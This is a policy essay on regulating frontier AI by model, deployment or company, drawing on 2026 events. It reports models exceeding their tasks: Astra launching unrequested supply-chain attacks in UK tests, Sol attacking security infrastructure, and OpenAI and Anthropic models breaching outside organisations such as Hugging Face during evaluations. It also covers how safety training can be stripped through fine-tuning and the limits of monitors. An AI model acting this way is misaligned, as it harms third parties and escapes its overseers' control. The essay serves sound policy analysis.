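Governments may not follow a developer's distinction between releases. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both products stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, even though Fable 5 had stricter filters than Mythos 5.

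### GPT-6 Astra's staged release

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Some of the cybersecurity evidence came from long tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

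The security company Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One route to a Critical classification requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, so classifying Astra still involved judgement.

Having placed the model at the highest level, OpenAI released it in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access scheme for vetted defenders, would follow, while ordinary customers would get a version with stricter limits. OpenAI compared how often each model completed legitimate security tasks with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue:

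| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming (authorised mock attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With ordinary access, Astra completed slightly fewer of these tasks than Sol, although Astra is much more capable. A rule that tested only the public products could therefore have ranked Sol as the more capable model. These figures also don't measure what a determined attacker could get, because they show how the safeguards treat legitimate work, not how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

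Daybreak Blue leaves some safeguards on. Even with it, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. Some of OpenAI's pre-release capability results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access. Those results overstate what ordinary customers would get and may understate what the weights could do without any limits.

### The UK test with the filters off

In September 2026 AISI reported a test of what Astra would do without its cyber filters. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other programs depend on. The targets were simulated open-source maintainers, who look after freely shared software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

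According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the company's automatic filters for hacking, and tested a pre-release version of Astra entirely in simulation. TNW reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

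The percentage depends on how often a model attempts an attack and how skilled it is at completing one. Astra's higher figure could mean that it attempted more attacks, that it completed a larger share of its attempts, or both.

In a different test, OpenAI had given Astra and Sol very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. A model can evidently stay within the limits of its task in one setting and exceed them in another. Socket cautions that Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's tests does not show that it will stay within those limits everywhere.

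AISI explained when describing an earlier test that it switches filters off to measure a model's underlying capabilities, in conditions that don't reflect public access. Its Astra result is not an estimate of how often the public version attacks software projects, because that version has its filters on and its customers mostly give it other work.

The result is still relevant to the public version. An external filter can block an action without changing the model's inclination to take it, so the public version may depend on its filters and monitors in similar situations. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour runs while the agent works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Finding out how well these safeguards work would require repeating the simulation with them switched on.

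### ChatGPT agent: the model or its tools

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as having High capability in biology. It is unclear whether this label applied to the model alone or to the model together with its tools. OpenAI's thresholds describe models, but a new deployment can prompt an assessment.

A developer could run the tests with and without the tools to find out whether the weights alone were enough for the High label. If they were, every product built on them should have had the same label. Otherwise, the same weights in a plain chat window might have been below High.

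In biology, the weights probably matter more than the tools. OpenAI's four tests for Astra at the High level consist of questions about laboratory work, though a web browser might still help the model find an obscure procedure. In cybersecurity, the tools matter more, since a model can't attack a network without some way of sending commands to it. The most cautious interpretation of the 2025 label is that OpenAI classified the combination it was launching.

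OpenAI's more recent practice is to classify the model itself, as it did when it gave Astra the Critical label. When it later launched "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra, it described them in an appendix to Astra's system card. This is efficient, but always-on agents could create risks that shorter tests of the same model would miss.

Whichever reading is right, testers have to examine the safeguards in the finished product. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes how American and British government testers examined complete configurations of OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT agent, because weaknesses could arise anywhere between the model's output and the user's experience. The British team submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its engineering, policies or filters.

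### Vetted access, internal use and fine-tuning

A restricted service is still a deployment, even if it has only a few dozen users. With **vetted access**, the developer relies less on filters and more on knowing who the user is, so it must consider how an attacker might pass the checks or take over an approved account. OpenAI plans for compromised trusted accounts, and individuals must turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue. Approval can also be limited to one field. Anthropic's scheme for life scientists relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1, while a separate scheme will cover the cyber safeguards.

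**Internal use** is deployment to the developer's own staff and automated systems. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and containment at all stages of training. For Astra, it encrypted saved copies of the model, required new versions to pass alignment tests before internal use, and had its monitors alert staff who could stop a task.

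Giving outside testers a model without filters carries similar risks. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI was running these tests with the filters off and open internet access, so it had to rely on its own monitoring in place of the missing safeguards.

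**Fine-tuning access** can weaken the refusals trained into a model while leaving the provider's external filters in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. A provider can detect such an attack and withdraw access, but it needs to test the altered version as a new release. OpenAI says that filters that detect warning signs in a model's internal activity have to be tuned separately for each model. Extensive fine-tuning might therefore make these filters less accurate, and they may need adjusting.

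### Open weights and stolen weights

The two-step approach depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. When someone downloads the weights, the only safeguards that come with them are the trained refusals, which can be very cheap to remove. MAIAM cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 in computing.

For an open-weight release, the developer should therefore assume that the safeguards will be off. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, training the model for harmful uses before releasing it. Testing a release with its refusals intact still helps predict what ordinary users will experience, but it does little to protect against a capable attacker. The developer also can't test every altered version that people make.

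Theft has the same effect on a hosted model. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the full capabilities of both, whichever product the weights came from. Weight security is therefore a safeguard that all releases of a model share, and a flaw in it weakens the protection of every release.

Anthropic acknowledged this danger for Mythos 5. It thought a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe such states were currently prioritising this, and it did not consider the risk higher than for other models on general sale. That makes the threat less pressing, but states' priorities could change even if the model does not.

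The clearest reason to record what a model can do without its safeguards, however good they are, is that its weights may be open or stolen. Under the EU's rule, safeguards don't take a model out of the systemic-risk category, which fits this concern. Mondaq lists the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that can influence systemic risk under the EU's approach.

### Whether access limits last

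Developers have a good case for treating releases separately. The same skill that lets an attacker exploit a flaw lets a defender find and repair it. If every release of a model needed the same limits, a company would have to either withhold useful abilities from hospitals and software maintainers or offer them to everyone. OpenAI's results suggest that companies can avoid this choice. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws, but still declined most of the advanced requests outside the scheme's purpose.

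Safeguards can also improve as models do. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the refusal rate rose from 59 percent for Sol to 91.5 percent for Astra. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Most of this evidence comes from companies that wanted to release the models, although outside groups did some of the testing.

The case against relying on access limits is that a company can loosen them, and often has a reason to. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and the company plans to widen access to Astra's cyber abilities. In September 2026 Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access, although the model was at least as strong in cybersecurity as its predecessor. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin than it eventually wants, so this may have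 been a careful adjustment. But a series of reasonable adjustments could give the public product many of the abilities that the limits were meant to restrict.

Safeguards can also change quickly. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard, hidden from users, that made it less effective at helping to develop competing AI models. Anthropic replaced it with a visible switch to a Claude Opus model within 48 hours of a hostile reaction, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The change made the product more honest without altering the weights, but it left the published description of the safeguards out of date two days after release.

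Coverage can be uneven even when the policy stays the same. OpenAI does not run its misalignment monitor on Astra in one programming interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In another, OpenAI can't link certain requests into a single history or automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI also recognises that a user could split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several accounts or products. A test that examines one conversation at a time would probably miss this.

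A capability result can remain useful while the weights and available tools stay much the same. A judgement about safeguards goes out of date sooner, because the filters, users and known jailbreaks keep changing. A developer that relies on access limits should therefore retest a release whenever it relaxes a filter, admits a new group of users or adds a product, even if it hasn't changed the model.

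## Should the threshold apply to the model, the deployment or the company?

Developers can assess a model once and then judge each release separately, because they write their own procedures and know their own products. A law also has to work when companies would rather avoid it and when regulators see only what companies show them. Drafters can attach the threshold to the model, each deployment, the company or some combination of these, and each choice has serious advocates. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 bear on the dispute over how early a developer's duties have to begin.

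### The case for the model

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once people have access to a model, and models spread quickly. Rules for sectors such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure apply to users whom a regulator can identify in advance, but a general-purpose model can also reach criminals and hostile governments.

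Using a model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than could build it. Weights also leak. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week others had posted them on several websites. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Thieves can also take weights before a company releases a model, so a rule that applies only to finished products may take effect too late.

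Regulating the model also saves work. If a thousand firms build products on one model, its developer can test once whether it helps people make weapons, so the firms don't need to hire virologists to repeat the test.

Critics reply that a growing share of what AI can do comes from outside the training run. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these "non-model gains". They include extra computation while the model runs, better software around it, and restricted assets such as classified data on software flaws. In one example, a technique that uses more computation on each answer let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. A dense model of that size would need about 420 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, by the formula given earlier, so a compute threshold will practically never cover it.

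Defenders of model rules can answer that the underlying model still limits what the extra software achieves. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, concede that many of the best-known agent systems ran on frontier models or models close to the frontier. But as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best results still need the best model. Goemans and colleagues want to keep model rules and add other kinds of rule.

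Model thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) accepts that legislators will have to update thresholds, but argues that they keep a law narrow and proportionate in the meantime.

A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would go out of date more slowly, but as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out, it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Heim and Koessler's approach uses compute to determine who must test, which removes much of that incentive, though a developer could still test badly.

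### The case for the deployment

Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes between the use of AI within a country and the development of increasingly capable systems at the global frontier. He considers regulating use broadly feasible and already under way. He thinks regulating frontier development raises a verification problem that earlier dual-use technologies did not pose in the same way.

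The harm an output does also depends on facts that nobody can see during training. Anderljung and colleagues favour rules on models, but they give the example of copywriting, which a company can use for internal communications and a propagandist can use for disinformation. A rule on deployments can take account of who the users are, how many there are and what tools they have.

Such a rule can also exempt most of the industry. Goemans and colleagues observe that language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents mostly don't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. But a firm that builds a coding agent much more capable than the model inside it is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the added risk.

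Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules stay so light in practice. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems affecting people's access to jobs or services. On their reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. This is a good objection to rules that cover every business using a model, but a law could regulate only the developer's own releases. Biometric Update describes a federal bill that identifies models by compute and forbids their deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer takes part in a government evaluation programme.

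Even a rule on developers' releases is poorly suited to dangers that arise before release. If training has made a model deceptive, the problem is in the weights, and customers have little chance of detecting it. Tests before release might find it, but by then the model may already have acted deceptively inside the developer's network.

Limits on particular users can also end up applying to everyone. The US directive that stopped access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 required approval only for foreign nationals. According to FGS Global (2026), Anthropic said this effectively forced it to disable both models for all customers worldwide. Presumably the company couldn't check every user's nationality. A regulator that wants to restrict one group needs to know whether the developer can tell who belongs to it.

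### The case for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers, whatever their models are like. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing or training advanced general-purpose AI. They chose spending because companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models.

They ask what counts as a new model when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and build software around existing ones. Requiring a full disclosure after every small change would be unworkable, but a looser definition could miss an important change. Under their proposal, a company might instead have to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. It might also have to report major decisions between those dates. These duties would apply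 whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

American law regulates some industries by product and others by company. Regulators approve drugs individually because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier. The law regulates banks as companies because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Lawfare discusses a related plan for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the courts.

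A rule that applies to the company also covers risks that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security systems. A company might also have a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge, and the risk might come from using them together.

The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to divide the spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be easy to spot.

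Smaller developers are a more serious difficulty. The 2024 estimate cited earlier puts the computing cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. A company with no other costs could pay for 14 such runs in a year without reaching $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models from developers behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, and that society would have to make its infrastructure harder to attack.

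Goemans and colleagues add that company rules can turn into mere paperwork, and that licensing may protect established firms from competitors. Rules for companies also need clear definitions. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth at least $1 billion to have a charter from Congress, but her framework doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It's unclear, for example, whether a supermarket that fine-tunes a model for its website would count.

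### Proposals that combine the units

Sexton (2026) argues in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that regulation has to manage risks from both developing and using AI. Several American proposals from 2026 do this by classifying the model first and then varying the duties by company, release, or both.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that build models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A covered developer would report every six months on the risks of all the models it offers to outsiders and of any substantially riskier models it uses internally.

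It would also publish a system card when it released a model for general access that was materially more capable than its earlier ones, or had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. A company that loosened a model's filters without changing its weights could therefore have to publish a new system card, whereas SB 53 leaves that case largely to the developer's own criteria. A release to vetted customers is not general access, so it would apparently appear only in the six-monthly report.

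The FRONTIER Act, a House bill set out in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), starts from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model would publish a report with each new or substantially modified release. Heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main additional duties |
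|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, reports on risks that include internal use |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes an earlier House draft that based its tiers on revenue alone. Spending is the better measure, because a company can train a dangerous model before it earns much. The FRONTIER Act still has a revenue condition, so a company that had spent $5 billion but earned almost no revenue would have only the basic duties.

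Combining conditions in this way narrows a law, because a developer that fails to meet any one of them is not covered. A small company with an efficient training method could fall short of both the compute and financial conditions in Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic recognises part of this problem and suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds by rule, but the summary does not mention a power to lower them.

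None of these proposals is law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft, based on Anthropic's framework, that would let the government stop a model only if it persuaded a federal judge. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain under a divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the White House accord technology executives signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

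### The 2026 incidents and the timing of duties

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards and gained access to the internet, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that only OpenAI staff could use. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release this model and deactivated it after the incident.

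The behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, CyberScoop reports. A monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED.

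On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

A rule that began at release would never have applied to OpenAI's prototype. Waiting until release to judge the danger would not have made sense either, because the company had weaker protections around the test than around its commercial products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

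A rule on models could have applied in time, depending on its exemptions. The EU Act's exclusion for research before release might cover the prototype, but the European Commission would probably treat the prototype as part of a released model if both came from the same large pre-training run. OpenAI says the prototype is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't establish whether the two share a pre-training run.

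A company rule would have covered OpenAI regardless of the model, and it fits this incident well because the failures included shared research infrastructure and a decision by on-call staff. But SB 53 already places duties on large developers, and the incident still fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The problem was the law's reporting requirements, most of which apply only to incidents that cause actual harm.

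State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if the governor had signed it. This is plausible because the bill imposed duties from before training onward, but Wiener is not neutral and no court has tested the claim.

The newer proposals differ on whether loss of control must cause injury to be reportable. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without requiring injury, so the act would probably have covered the July attack. Anthropic's framework keeps the condition that loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. A breach like Anthropic's own could therefore go unreported unless it met the framework's separate test for deception.

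Six-monthly reports alone would have done little to prevent the attack, because such a danger develops over weeks. A duty to contain and monitor models during tests would have been more relevant. On 22 August OpenAI asked California to extend its law to the monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026).

### Four cases

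The table below compares simple versions of the rules. The model rule applies from the start of training if the planned compute exceeds a threshold. The deployment rule applies when outsiders get access, and is based on the risk with safeguards in place. The company rule applies to all AI work by a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on that work. The mixed rule classifies the model by compute and then sets duties for each deployment, including internal use.

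| Case | Model rule | Deployment rule | Company rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release to vetted users | Applies, with the same duties as for a public release | Applies, with duties suited to the users | Applies if the developer is large | Applies, with duties suited to the users |
| Internal use only | Applies | Does not apply | Applies if the developer is large | Applies |
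| Open weights | Applies before publication | Applies at publication, but may test the wrong version | Applies if the developer is large | Applies before publication |
| Below-threshold model in a powerful agent system | Does not apply | Applies if the tests include the whole system | Applies if the system's builder is large | Does not apply |

**Restricted release.** A pure model rule applies the same requirements to a service for a few dozen vetted security researchers as to a public chatbot, so it will either burden the restricted service too much or protect the public too little. The deployment rule handles the difference better but may leave no record of what a thief could do with the weights. A mixed rule can require both that record and safeguards suited to the customers. The company rule applies only to large developers, and the law would need further duties to specify how they should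 treat the release.

By design, the deployment rule does not cover a model that is only used internally. Drafters could count the developer's staff as users, as the mixed rule does, but a company might still argue that an evaluation is not a "use" of the model. After July 2026, a sensible drafter would mention testing explicitly. The model rule avoids this argument unless it has a research exemption, and the company rule avoids it for any developer above its spending threshold.

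For models with open weights, the deployment rule applies only at publication, and a test with safeguards on would measure refusals that anyone with the weights can remove. The model and mixed rules can require worst-case testing before publication. The company rule would not cover a strong model from a developer that spent $300 million. None of the four rules has much effect on anonymous people who modify the weights later.

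**A weaker model in a powerful system.** Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A compute threshold in effect treats them as less dangerous, and the mixed rule has the same flaw. The company rule helps if the developer of the small models also builds the system, but not if a start-up assembles it from models that other companies published. The deployment rule could apply to the start-up if the regulator finds it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to pick out the few important systems from so many.

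The mixed rule handles three of these cases reasonably well. It could cover the fourth if a regulator could designate a system that performs as well as a covered model on tests of dangerous abilities, much as the European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold. The company rule does poorly in the last two cases, which suggests that a developer's size is a better guide to how much reporting it can handle than to whether its model is dangerous.

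### Testing costs, gaps and evasion

Testing every deployment from scratch would take a lot of time. Suppose a full assessment takes 20 working days, the period the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and a company offers one model in five products. Five full assessments would take 100 days. If the company instead spent 20 days testing the model's underlying abilities once and, say, five days on each product's safeguards, the total would be 45. The time saved depends on the products sharing the same weights and similar tools. An agent with access to a live network might need the full 20 days again.

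Laws that choose different units or figures also leave gaps. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but below those of California, New York and Illinois. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that even states with similar definitions may count compute differently, so that one state covers a model and another doesn't. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York and California impose duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would also have imposed them on compute providers and auditors.

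The FRONTIER Act would remove some of this variety by barring states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how businesses use and deploy AI. But a start-up that builds a dangerous agent from small models might escape both federal and state rules, because it would not be a frontier developer under federal law, and the state bills that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe concern decisions such as hiring and lending.

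Without a statute, officials may restrict releases case by case. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers can't plan for a threshold that nobody has written down, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order under the act. They would have to give written reasons for the order, and it could be challenged in court.

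Companies can also evade each kind of rule in a different way. Under a model rule, a developer can keep a training run just below the threshold, or describe further training as the start of a new model. Under a deployment rule, it can call a release a "preview", or describe its customers as testers. Under a company rule, it can move spending to a partner that it does not formally control. Regulators can address the first two by looking at what the company did, such as how much computation it used to train the weights and how many people had access, rather than at the labels it chose. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official set the criteria for a "substantial" modification within 180 days, so that developers could not choose their own. Partnerships are harder to address, because two companies can share models, chips and staff without common ownership, and a rule that counts only affiliates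 would treat them as separate.
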